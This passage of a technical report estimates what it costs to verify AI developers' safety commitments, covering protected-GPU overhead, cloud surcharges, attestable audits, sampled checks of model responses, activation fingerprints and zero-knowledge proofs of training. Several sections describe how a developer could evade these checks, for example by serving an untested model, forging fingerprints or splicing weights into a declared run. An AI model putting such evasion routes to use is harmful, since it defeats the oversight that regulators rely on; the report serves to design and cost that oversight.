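Developers can also reduce the loss by dividing the work differently among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid served the 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of eight, which halved the loss and still gave 94% of the throughput. With a larger model of 397 billion parameters, each GPU handled whole requests and whole groups of weights, which avoided the most frequent exchanges between GPUs. The loss fell from 11% with 4,000-token prompts to 2% with 32,000-token prompts. When two GPUs shared each matrix in the smaller model, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew.

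Training has a higher overhead than serving because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step, with no long stretch of text generation to mask the delay. The 8-bit run had the highest overhead because the lower precision sped up the arithmetic without reducing the amount of data exchanged.

Differences of one or two percentage points in these results mean little. Most figures for the 229-billion-parameter model come from single runs, and one workload (a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer, with 32 requests at a time) showed a loss of 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another. Asad and Grunseid repeated that workload five times with protection and five times without, in two sessions, to get the range of 2.8 to 3.6%.

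### Tests by other researchers

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found throughput losses of 4 to 8% on Nvidia's older H100. The losses shrank with longer inputs and more requests at a time. Their result is close to the B200 figures, and it is useful because a university has less reason than a vendor to want a low number. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200, where overhead is high for small inputs and batches and falls as they grow.

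The ETH researchers also ran models on protected CPUs, without a GPU. Throughput fell by less than 10% on one CPU but by 12 to 24% when the model was split across two, partly because the link between them encrypts all traffic. This hardware is quite different from a B200 machine, so the result is good independent evidence that communication between chips causes the overhead.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a less favourable result for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on one H100. Under load, throughput was 11.5 to 20.2% lower with protection, and the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. Because the test used a single GPU, none of this loss came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. If Asad and Grunseid are right about the causes, most of it came from the connection to the processor, and better software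 could recover much of it.

A developer that turns on confidential computing without changing its software can therefore expect to lose between 10% and 40% of its throughput. The low figures are realistic for a company that employs engineers who specialize in serving software, as all the leading developers do.

### What cloud companies charge

Cloud prices give another measure of the overhead, since they reflect what customers pay. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an hourly surcharge of about $0.98 for each protected H100, 0.25 cents for each virtual processor and 0.02 cents for each gibibyte of memory. According to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine pricing*, a machine with eight H100s, 208 virtual processors and about 1,871 GB of memory costs $88.49 an hour on demand. Protecting hardware of that size would add $7.84 an hour for the GPUs, $0.53 for the processors and $0.42 for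 the memory, or $8.78 in all, which is 9.9% of the on-demand price.

The percentage is higher for customers who pay less for the machine.

| How the customer rents | Eight-GPU machine, per hour | Surcharge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $88.49 | $8.78 | 10% |
| Flexible start time | $38.32 | $4.10 | 11% |
| Spot (Google can take the machine back) | $27.02 | $3.51 | 13% |
| Three-year contract | $38.86 | $8.78 | 23% |

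Google lists no discounted surcharge for long contracts, so the last row uses the on-demand surcharge. A large developer with a negotiated price might pay less.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, appears to charge nothing extra for confidential computing in at least one region. In East US 2, the price-tracking site CloudPrice lists both a confidential machine with one H100 (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*) and the ordinary version (*Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*) at $6.98 an hour. The two have the same GPU memory, main memory and number of virtual processors. But customers can rent the confidential machine in only 4 regions, compared with 28 for the ordinary one. The confidential machine also lacks some features, according to Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series*. For instance, Microsoft can't move it to other hardware while it is running, so maintenance is more likely to interrupt a customer's work.

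These are list prices, which reflect each company's sales strategy as much as its costs. The choice of provider affects the price much more than the surcharge does. Google's ordinary price works out at $11.06 an hour for each H100, so a customer could pay less for a protected H100 at Azure than for an unprotected one at Google.

The slowdown also raises the customer's cost per answer. With the 4 to 8% loss that Chrapek and colleagues measured, an answer from a protected H100 would cost about 4 to 9% more at Azure's prices and about 15 to 20% more at Google's on-demand prices. Developers that own their chips avoid the surcharge and face only the slowdown and the cost of setting up and maintaining the system.

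### What the low price leaves out

Confidential computing also requires trust in the hardware, which the benchmarks and price lists don't measure. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the system was secure. A verifier of their machine has to trust that Intel and Nvidia designed their chips correctly, keep their signing keys safe, and would not sign a false statement under government pressure. Two American companies that already buy these chips may accept that, but a Chinese verifier checking an American developer has far less reason to. An American verifier would have the same doubts about attestations from Chinese chips.

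Chip makers also exclude some physical attacks from their guarantees. This matters more for AI safety checks than for the original purpose of confidential computing, which was to reassure customers who rent machines from a large cloud company. The cloud company's staff could open the machines, but the company would risk losing thousands of other customers. An AI developer that wants to fake a safety check on its own hardware has the chips, skilled engineers, plenty of time and perhaps a great deal to gain. Attestations are therefore more convincing when the developer rents its machines from a company with no stake in its success, or when an inspector can confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals would reduce the risk, but none of the benchmarks include their cost.

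Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in protected environments, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several. Manufacturers can fix some of them with updates, and because the attestation identifies the version in use, verifiers can refuse machines that haven't been updated. But an update doesn't restore confidence in old attestations. If somebody discovers in 2027 that a weakness allowed forgery throughout 2026, a regulator can no longer rely on the 2026 records from the affected chips.

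A developer could reduce its dependence on one manufacturer by running the same check on several kinds of protected hardware. An outsider could then rely on whichever it trusts, or accept the result only if all of them agree. But as Schnabl and colleagues note, this puts the secrets in several places, and a weakness in any one of them could expose the weights.

Engineering work is another hidden cost. The low overheads in the B200 tests depend on changes to the serving software, which engineers have to maintain as the software develops. Slow servers are also harder to diagnose, because Nvidia switches off detailed GPU timing and profiling in protected mode to avoid leaking secrets. Measurements can be wrong too. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a loss of 16% on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in an abnormal state. They had to restart the machine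 between runs to get reliable results.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns work that spans several machines. All the B200 tests used one machine, whose eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. This is enough for many models, but companies also split the serving of large models across machines, for example by having some process prompts and others generate answers. Protected mode blocks the feature they normally use to send data straight from a GPU to the network. The data must instead pass through both machines' processors to get from one GPU to the other. Asad and Grunseid explain why this is slower but did not measure how much slower.

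The gap matters even more for training, because the largest runs use thousands of GPUs in many machines. The models in the training tests had only 41 and 43 billion parameters and fitted on one machine, so an overhead of 10 to 13% is probably too low an estimate for a leading developer's main training run. A new standard called TDISP should eventually bring network cards inside the protected environment and restore the direct route, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid used didn't yet support it.

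### Running safety tests in protected hardware

Safety tests avoid some of these difficulties because they need fewer machines and nobody is waiting for an answer. The model weights and the test questions both have to stay secret, and Schnabl and colleagues designed *Attestable Audits* to protect them.

The evaluator and a regulator first agree on the test's code and questions. The evaluator and the developer each check the attestation of a freshly started protected environment, then send it their encrypted files. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions. Anyone can look up this record in a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another protected environment, the software checks that the weights match the audited ones and can sign a statement connecting the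 prompt, the answer, the model and its test result.

The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three tests. It was slow and expensive because it used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment on a processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no protection | 2.04 | $2.61 |
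| GPU, no protection | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model on a protected CPU cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of the unprotected CPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Protection slowed the model by only about 10%, but it also required a machine twice as large, which doubled the hourly price.

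At these rates, a test with 1,000 questions of 4,096 tokens each would take 26 days and cost about $240 in the prototype. On the GPU it would take less than six hours and cost about $5. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary run, which would bring the test to about $25. The later B200 and H100 measurements suggest that the extra cost of running the model could be well below that. A zero-knowledge proof of a test this size would cost less than $40 for a larger model, so either method is affordable. The protected environment can run the developer's ordinary model and hide the questions, whereas the proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker.

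The prototype also shows how a hardware limit can weaken a result. To fit the model into memory, the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on the GPU. Their system can attest that the rounded model came from the larger one, but that doesn't mean the two are equally capable. If the test had measured whether a model could help build a weapon, rounding might have made the model look safer than the version customers would use. A developer relying on such a test should run the full model, which for the largest models requires a protected environment that spans several GPUs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of protected GPUs, but the B200 tests show that it now works on at least eight.

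Schnabl and colleagues also point out that their method could shift the cost of testing from regulators, which often have little money, to developers. The developer would pay for the protected machines, and the regulator would only have to approve the test and check the signatures. The evaluator would still have to write good questions and keep them secret, and cheaper hardware would not reduce the cost of that work.

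## Cheaper checks by sampling and recomputation

A verifier can avoid most of the work of checking a developer's responses by testing a small random sample. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of every response, and the verifier then picks a few hundred at random. For each one, the developer must either prove that the promised model produced it or let the verifier recompute it. The developer can't predict which responses the verifier will pick, so it risks being caught whenever it cheats.

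Customers have some reason to want such checks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them did not statistically match those produced by the published weights. Some mismatches may be honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that made answers worse for weeks before anyone detected it.

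### How many checks are enough

If a developer cheats on a share *f* of its responses, a random check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest one. The chance that at least one of *n* checks lands on a cheat is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a developer cheats on 1% of responses and the verifier checks 299 randomly chosen ones, the chance of missing all the cheating is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so the verifier has a 95% chance of catching the developer. This doesn't depend on the total number of responses, so 299 checks are enough whether the developer answers a hundred thousand requests a day or ten billion.

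| Share of responses with cheating | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula assumes that a check always detects a cheat. If it detects only a share *d* of them, *f* × *d* replaces *f*. In an example from *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a test detects only 1% of the cheats. About 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one. A lower chance may be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is large.

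Sampling makes even slow proofs affordable. zkLLM takes 0.39 seconds to prove each token, so proving 300 responses of 1,000 tokens each takes about 33 GPU-hours, or roughly $80 at $2.50 an hour. Solberg's newer prover would take about two GPU-hours and cost $5. Proving ten million such responses with it would take about 63,000 GPU-hours.

### What sampling requires

The developer has to fix its fingerprints before the verifier selects which responses to check. Otherwise it could answer customers with a cheaper model and run the promised one only for the selected responses. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes the choices a dishonest provider has when it must fix a record of the model's internal workings in advance. It can record the cheaper model's work and risk detection, or run the promised model as well and pay the full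 cost of honest service.

A provider that wants to save money gains nothing by running both models, but a developer may break a safety commitment for other reasons. It might serve an untested model because customers prefer it, and pay to run the tested one alongside. Much of the research on sampling assumes that cheating providers want to cut costs. Guo and colleagues, for instance, explicitly exclude attacks that raise the provider's computing costs.

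The choice of what to check also has to be unpredictable. The auditor in Guo and colleagues' system sends requests that look like any customer's and reveals its identity only after the answer arrives. A verifier could instead select from the published list of fingerprints, using a random number that the developer doesn't control. Letting the developer derive the selection from its own records is riskier, because it can keep changing a record slightly until the selection misses the cheating. *FlashProve-Next*, which samples pieces of the computation inside a single response, accounts for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and therefore needs 315 samples. With an external random seed and a less strict security target, it needs 153.

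A developer could also leave responses off the list. One remedy is to send each customer the fingerprint along with the response, so that customers can check the list for their own fingerprints and report any that are missing.

Finally, sampling works only if a single unchecked response cannot cause the harm. If one response in a million contains dangerous instructions, 299 checks have a 0.03% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 3 million checks.

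### Rerunning responses on a trusted copy

Rerunning a response is much cheaper than proving it. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so rerunning 300 responses of 1,000 tokens would cost about a dollar. But reruns often differ even when nobody has cheated. In one study they cite, the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the model always chose the token it rated most likely. Rounding varies slightly from run to run, and a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

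The main method in *DiFR* avoids this problem by checking one token at a time. Many systems pick each token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position.

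Suppose the copy gives "river" a total of 8.31 and "stream" 8.30. A provider that chose "stream" is probably honest, because rounding can reverse such a small gap. Rounding could not explain the choice of a token with a total of 5. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps that honest providers produce. Honest providers and the verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time.

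Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It needed only 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between the original model and one with weights rounded to 4 bits. When the provider rounded only the stored results of earlier tokens, to 8 bits, the method typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest change to detect was a slight increase in the randomness of the model's choices. For one model, the standard score could not reliably detect it when the honest providers used different types of GPU, but a few thousand tokens were enough when everyone used the same type.

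A short response may therefore contain too little evidence to tell whether the provider cheated. Pooling many responses helps if the provider cheats on all of them, but if it cheats subtly on one in a hundred, the honest responses dilute the evidence.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. It records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer because rounding affects large values least. An ordinary hash would not work, since even the smallest rounding difference changes it completely. TOPLOC stores the values as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A 1,000-token response therefore needs about 8 kB, and ten million such responses need about 80 GB.

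The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the text and checks that the largest values agree within set tolerances. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the verifier accepted every honest response and rejected every response that came from a different model or an altered prompt, or that was computed with 16-bit numbers when the verifier's copy used more precise 32-bit ones. The margin was small for 8-bit numbers, which a cost-cutting provider is more likely to use.

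Checking is faster than generation with both methods because the verifier's copy of the model only has to read the text. Ong and colleagues say it can be up to 100 times faster, while Karvonen and colleagues put the usual gain at 3 to 5 times. Karvonen and colleagues also tested their own activation fingerprint, which identified 4-bit rounding from two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than existing methods.

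Activation fingerprints show that the promised model read the text, but not that it wrote it. A developer could have an untested model write every answer, then run the tested model over the text to produce valid fingerprints. If the developer can't pick the sampling seed afterwards, checking the tokens would expose this, because the untested model would often choose different tokens from the tested one. A developer that promises to serve the model it tested should therefore let verifiers check its tokens as well as its activations.

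### Checking models with secret weights

DiFR and TOPLOC both require a trusted copy of the weights. They suit companies that serve open models, or auditors whom a developer trusts with its weights, but an ordinary customer can't use them on a closed model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a way for customers to audit a service without the provider's help, using only the text it returns, but this evidence can be weak. In one of the paper's comparisons, a simple text classifier perfectly separated a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the original, but did little better than guessing with the 8-billion-parameter version.

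If the provider cooperates, the check can run in protected hardware. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations that enter and leave each block of layers, and the client has a selected block recomputed inside a trusted execution environment. Guo and colleagues' system recomputes the whole response at high precision on a protected processor and releases only a summary of how far the original run differed from this recomputation.

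In Guo and colleagues' method, each check takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original response, but the record-keeping for unchecked responses reduces throughput by 1% or less. For a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 checks would add at most about 0.3% to the total running time. For a service with a million requests a day, the same checks would take longer than answering all the requests, so a fixed number of checks is a much larger burden for a small developer.

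The test detected a substituted model in 42 to 99% of responses, but 8-bit rounding in only 1.3 to 10.3%. The proposal is therefore to run 3,000 checks a day and raise an alarm if the test flags four or more. A provider that used rounding on 10% of requests would set off the alarm on at least 30% of days, and almost certainly within a month.

The rule is poor at detecting rarer cheating. If the provider used rounding on 1% of requests and the test recognised 1% of those cases, the chance of an alarm in a month would be below 1%. Adding up the flags over the month would work better, since the total would include about nine true detections and only about one false one.

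*FlashProve-Next* keeps the weights hidden with cryptography and needs no trusted hardware, but its default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response. That limit is reasonable for catching a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but it is far too loose for safety, since changing a few words can turn a refusal into instructions. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

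### Proofs that check one path through the model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) applies sampling to the individual steps of a computation. The prover cryptographically commits to all the activations. The verifier picks one value in the output and checks that it follows from the values in the layer before, using the promised weights. It then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated values would work less well because similar models differ little in their early layers, so a random check there would probably find nothing wrong.

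On the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, making the cryptographic commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the model. Checking the new proof took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM's, but the new proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB. The 5.8 milliseconds covered activations for 64 token positions, so a longer response would take more time.

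The method is fast because it gives up certainty. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* points out that fingerprints and reruns generally offer a statistical guarantee, not a cryptographic one. Anchuri and colleagues assume that a cheater substitutes a model whose outputs differ substantially from those of the promised model. They compared the chat version of LLaMA-2 with the version before chat training and found measurable differences in every block of layers, although they used only 25 short texts. They also tried to forge activations, but none came close to passing in about 3.5 million path tests.

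A cleverer attacker might alter a single value. In a layer of 4,096 values, one random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it, and hitting it with 95% probability would take about 12,300 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the problem of protecting against arbitrary cheating on language models. Their proofs also reveal some of the weights and activations. The method therefore suits an open model, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights and mainly wants to know whether the developer has swapped the whole model.

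### Hiding test questions in encrypted prompts

In private inference, a provider runs a model on an encrypted prompt that it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to hide test tokens in the prompt. The user inserts three of them at random positions, and a trusted party has already calculated what the promised model should output for them. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so if it substituted a cheaper model, its outputs for those tokens wouldn't match. On the researchers' measure, rounding by an honest provider changed the outputs by at most 11, while a single extra training step changed them by at least 471.

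A provider could still process only some of the tokens and hope to include all three test tokens. A stronger version of the protocol therefore also mixes one of 100 noise patterns into the prompt, and a small program identifies the pattern from the output at each position with about 99% accuracy. The protocol requires the user to accept an answer only if every position matches. If errors were independent, an honest provider would fail at that rate on 72% of prompts with 128 tokens, so a practical version would have to allow some mismatches.

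The stronger version took 22 seconds to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM. Provers have since become faster than this protocol, which needed about 38 minutes for a 100-token answer. Solberg's prover handles 4,096 tokens of a much larger model in 92.5 seconds, though on a newer chip. The protocol is therefore useful mainly to customers who already pay for private inference and want a check at little extra cost. It also assumes that the weights are public and that the servers sharing the encrypted work do not collude. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a zero-knowledge proof's.

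### Which safety commitments a sample can support

Sampling works well for checking a promise to serve the tested model, because a developer that breaks the promise for commercial reasons will usually do so on a large share of responses. The verifier should sample separately from each important group of customers. If a developer serves an untested model only to one client with 0.01% of its traffic, 299 random checks across all traffic have a 3% chance of detecting it, but a single check of that client's responses would be enough.

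A promise to filter every response is harder to support. If a verifier checks 299 sampled responses and finds that all were filtered, it can be 95% confident that the developer skipped the filter on fewer than 1% of responses. At ten million responses a day, that still allows nearly 100,000 unfiltered ones. Lowering the limit to 100 would take about 300,000 checks. If each response has 1,000 tokens and the filter costs $3 per million tokens to run, rerunning it on the 300,000 sampled responses would cost about $900. A leading developer could afford that every day, but the sample could still miss an unfiltered response that does serious harm.

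## Estimated cost of verifying training runs and compute limits

Training is harder to check than serving because each step builds on the one before, so checking a few isolated samples reveals little about where the final weights came from. Researchers have produced proofs for single steps of fine-tuning. Under one detailed design, checking a whole run would take an estimated 2 to 10% of the run's budget, but nobody has built that system. A compute limit also requires evidence that the developer has no undeclared runs, which a proof of the declared run cannot provide.

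### Proofs of single steps and finished models

In each training step, the model processes some text (the forward pass), the software works back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and it then adjusts the weights slightly. A proof that a model produced a given answer covers only the forward pass.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved all three parts for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA might train 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Each proof covered one training step on one piece of text. On a single A100, it took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Making the cryptographic commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds,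 for totals of nearly 5 minutes and more than 13 minutes. Checking each proof took less than 4 seconds.

A developer could afford to prove a small training job. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of texts, 1,000 steps of 32 texts each on the larger model would take about 7,100 GPU-hours, or $18,000 at $2.50 an hour. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step for texts of 2,048 tokens. Another team needs to confirm that figure, since parts of the paper discuss Wi-Fi sensing, an unrelated topic.

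Proving training that updates every weight takes much longer. According to *zkLLMPoT*, an earlier system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier, and training a large language model takes many thousands of steps.

*zkLLMPoT* avoids this cost by checking the finished model. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer fixes the weights with a cryptographic commitment before the auditor reveals the test texts, then proves the model's score on them. In benchmarks of the main operations on 512-token texts, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

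The cost and the proof are both the same however long the training lasted. Because the proof contains no information about how much computing power the developer used or what data the model learned from, the method can verify a promise that a model passed a test, but not compliance with a compute cap.

### A design for checking a whole run

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to check the training itself. The developer records fingerprints throughout the run, an outside device records some of the same events, and an auditor demands proofs of randomly chosen pieces of the run.

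Before training starts, the developer publishes fingerprints of the training plan, the starting weights and the dataset. The plan, which stays secret, lists every operation in a training step. The fingerprints are Merkle roots, which the developer makes by hashing each piece of data, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. If the data contains a billion numbers, the developer can later prove that a given number is among them by revealing about 30 hashes. The auditor then picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them to show that the plan describes software that really runs.

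During training, the developer fingerprints six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that makes 756 fingerprints a step. Each step's record includes a hash of the previous record, so nobody can reorder or replace steps later. The developer also keeps the weights from the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for a model of this size.

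The developer supplies all these fingerprints and could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The auditor therefore attaches taps to the cables between machines. Each tap fingerprints the messages that pass through it, and the developer's record has to match those fingerprints. A weaker version needs no new equipment from the auditor and relies on network cards that can attest to their own software.

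Once the record is frozen, the auditor reveals which steps and layers to check. The developer loads the saved weights, reruns those parts on ordinary GPUs, and proves that randomly selected numbers follow from the plan and match both sets of fingerprints. For most large matrix products, the auditor selects 4,605 numbers. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

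To enforce a compute cap, each proof also includes a running total of operations and fails if the total exceeds the declared limit. Peigné and colleagues argue that a few cheap checks would expose most attempts to evade the cap on the monitored machines. A model with larger layers than declared would not match the fingerprint of the starting weights. Extra training steps would produce extra messages on the taps. A developer that used twice the declared data would have to use undeclared texts in half its steps, and seven random checks would catch it 99% of the time. If it used 10% more data, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance of catching it. The whole set would cost roughly $15,000 to $25,000.

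### The budget for a $100 million run

Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which they price at $100 million.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making every step exactly repeatable | $1.6 to 8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and 8 GPUs, then scaled up |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | $0.5 to 1.5 million | Estimate that assumes faster software than exists now |
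| Proofs of 10,610 random pieces | $0.33 million | Estimate |
| Storing recent weights | $50,000 a year | Estimate |
| Total | about $2 to 10 million | |

At these rates, a run that would have taken 100 days takes between 2 and 10 days longer.

Making training repeatable adds the most overhead. The auditor's method requires identical results every time, so the developer has to make its GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. In tests on Llama 7B, this slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of the attention step, where the work grows quickly with the length of the text. Training on longer texts could therefore exceed the budget.

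Two other items may be too low. The current fingerprinting software slows training by up to 3.3%, more than twice the upper figure in the table. Large models also require GPUs within a machine to share each matrix, and existing methods of making that traffic repeatable reduce link speed by at least 64%. Peigné and colleagues calculate that this could add 6 to 10% to the time each step takes. They expect the delay to be much smaller in practice, because the GPUs can calculate while they wait for data, but they have not tested this on a full run. If all three items were at the high end, the overhead would exceed 20%, close to the worst result that Asad and Grunseid measured for training in protected hardware.

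The random proofs look cheap because most of them are small. A proof of one operation costs about $12. A proof of all 126 layers takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs $14,000, so the budget includes only ten. Even these ten cover little of each training step, because the calculation assumes a slice of 2,048 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in Llama 3.1 405B correspond to about 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 160 million tokens for each of the 100,000 steps that the budget assumes. A $14,000 proof would therefore cover less than one part in 70,000 of the text in a real step. The auditor would have to choose slices at random as well as steps, and would check a very small part of the run.

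### Why the estimate fell from 500,000 times to a few percent

Peigné and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. A $100 million run would then cost $50 trillion. This is compatible with the lower estimate for the new design because existing methods prove every operation, while the new design proves only a sample.

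Sampling makes a matrix product far less expensive to prove. In Llama 3.1 405B, a typical product for 2,048 tokens has 33.6 million results, each the sum of 16,384 multiplications. At the proving speed and GPU price that Peigné and colleagues assume, proving every result would cost about $27,000, while proving a sample of 4,605 would cost about $4. The design saves far more by leaving most products in most steps unproved.

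A second saving comes from the form of the proof. The new design checks the floating-point arithmetic the GPU performed, whereas most earlier systems prove a whole-number version of the model. Its special circuits need about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, while a general-purpose prover that emulates the arithmetic in software needs roughly 1,000 processor cycles. These circuits are a real technical advance if they work as described, but they account for a small part of the difference.

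Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than checking every step. If a developer cheats in 1% of steps and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing all the cheating is about 1 in 23,000. But if the developer cheats in only one step out of 100,000, the auditor has only a 1% chance of picking that step.

A developer could break a promise about training by secretly training a model on other machines, swapping its weights into the declared run between two steps, and continuing honestly from there. Baker and colleagues describe attacks like this, which join records from different runs, and warn that random checks will probably miss the single step where the records join. They recommend testing every stretch of training in a way that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The fingerprints in the new design would have to support a similar test, since a fingerprint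 alone doesn't show how far the weights moved.

### What the design leaves out

The proposal covers dense models, which use all their weights for every token, during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many leading models do not fit that description. Peigné and colleagues list three cases that need further work.

Mixture-of-experts models select which weights to use for each token as they process it, so the developer can't list every operation in advance. The record would have to include each selection, and the proof would have to show that each one was correct. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own answers, so the auditor must check both how it produced them and how it was trained on them. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a simple program can grade the answers. If a separate AI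 model does the grading, someone has to verify its training too. When a run is spread over several data centres, one auditor may not be able to tap every link between them.

The taps also capture only traffic between machines. GPUs inside the same machine exchange data over internal links that the auditor cannot observe, so there is no outside record of that part of the work.

Chips occasionally make errors without flagging them, which complicates the demand for exact results. Peigné and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame its changes on faulty chips. Nobody yet has a reliable test to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes.

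The largest technical risk is in proving the backward pass. When Peigné and colleagues wrote, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, 405,000 times smaller than the one in the budget. If that attempt met a fundamental obstacle, they would have to redesign the system.

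Researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept for verification could be ready in about 36 months, or around mid-2029, if work on 13 open problems goes well. They estimate 6 to 10 years for the main alternative, new chips designed for verification. Both figures are their own judgement, and they favour the first route. A proof of concept in 2029 would still be some way from routine use on the largest training runs.

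### Chips, sensors, reruns and staff

Most proposals for verifying training do not depend on zero-knowledge proofs. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, focusing on agreements between states that may try hard to cheat.

| Layer | What it does | Main cost or weakness |
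|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | Existing chips are probably too easy to tamper with |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips or machines exchange | The links closest to the chips are very fast and hard to modify |
| Sensors and reruns | Meters estimate total use, and trusted machines repeat samples of the declared work | Wide margins of error, and perhaps millions of sensors |
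| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report breaches privately to the verifier | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff about a narrow set of topics | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence without cooperation | Hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues give few prices, but by their figures, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion if current chips prove insecure. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and many more exist now. Taps and sensors avoid this expense because technicians can attach them to existing machines. However, a tap on a fast link could fill a one-terabyte drive in seconds, so it would have to store only a random sample of the traffic.

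Research spending has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for one family of security devices in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Together, these sums roughly equal the cost of checking one $100 million training run under the new design.

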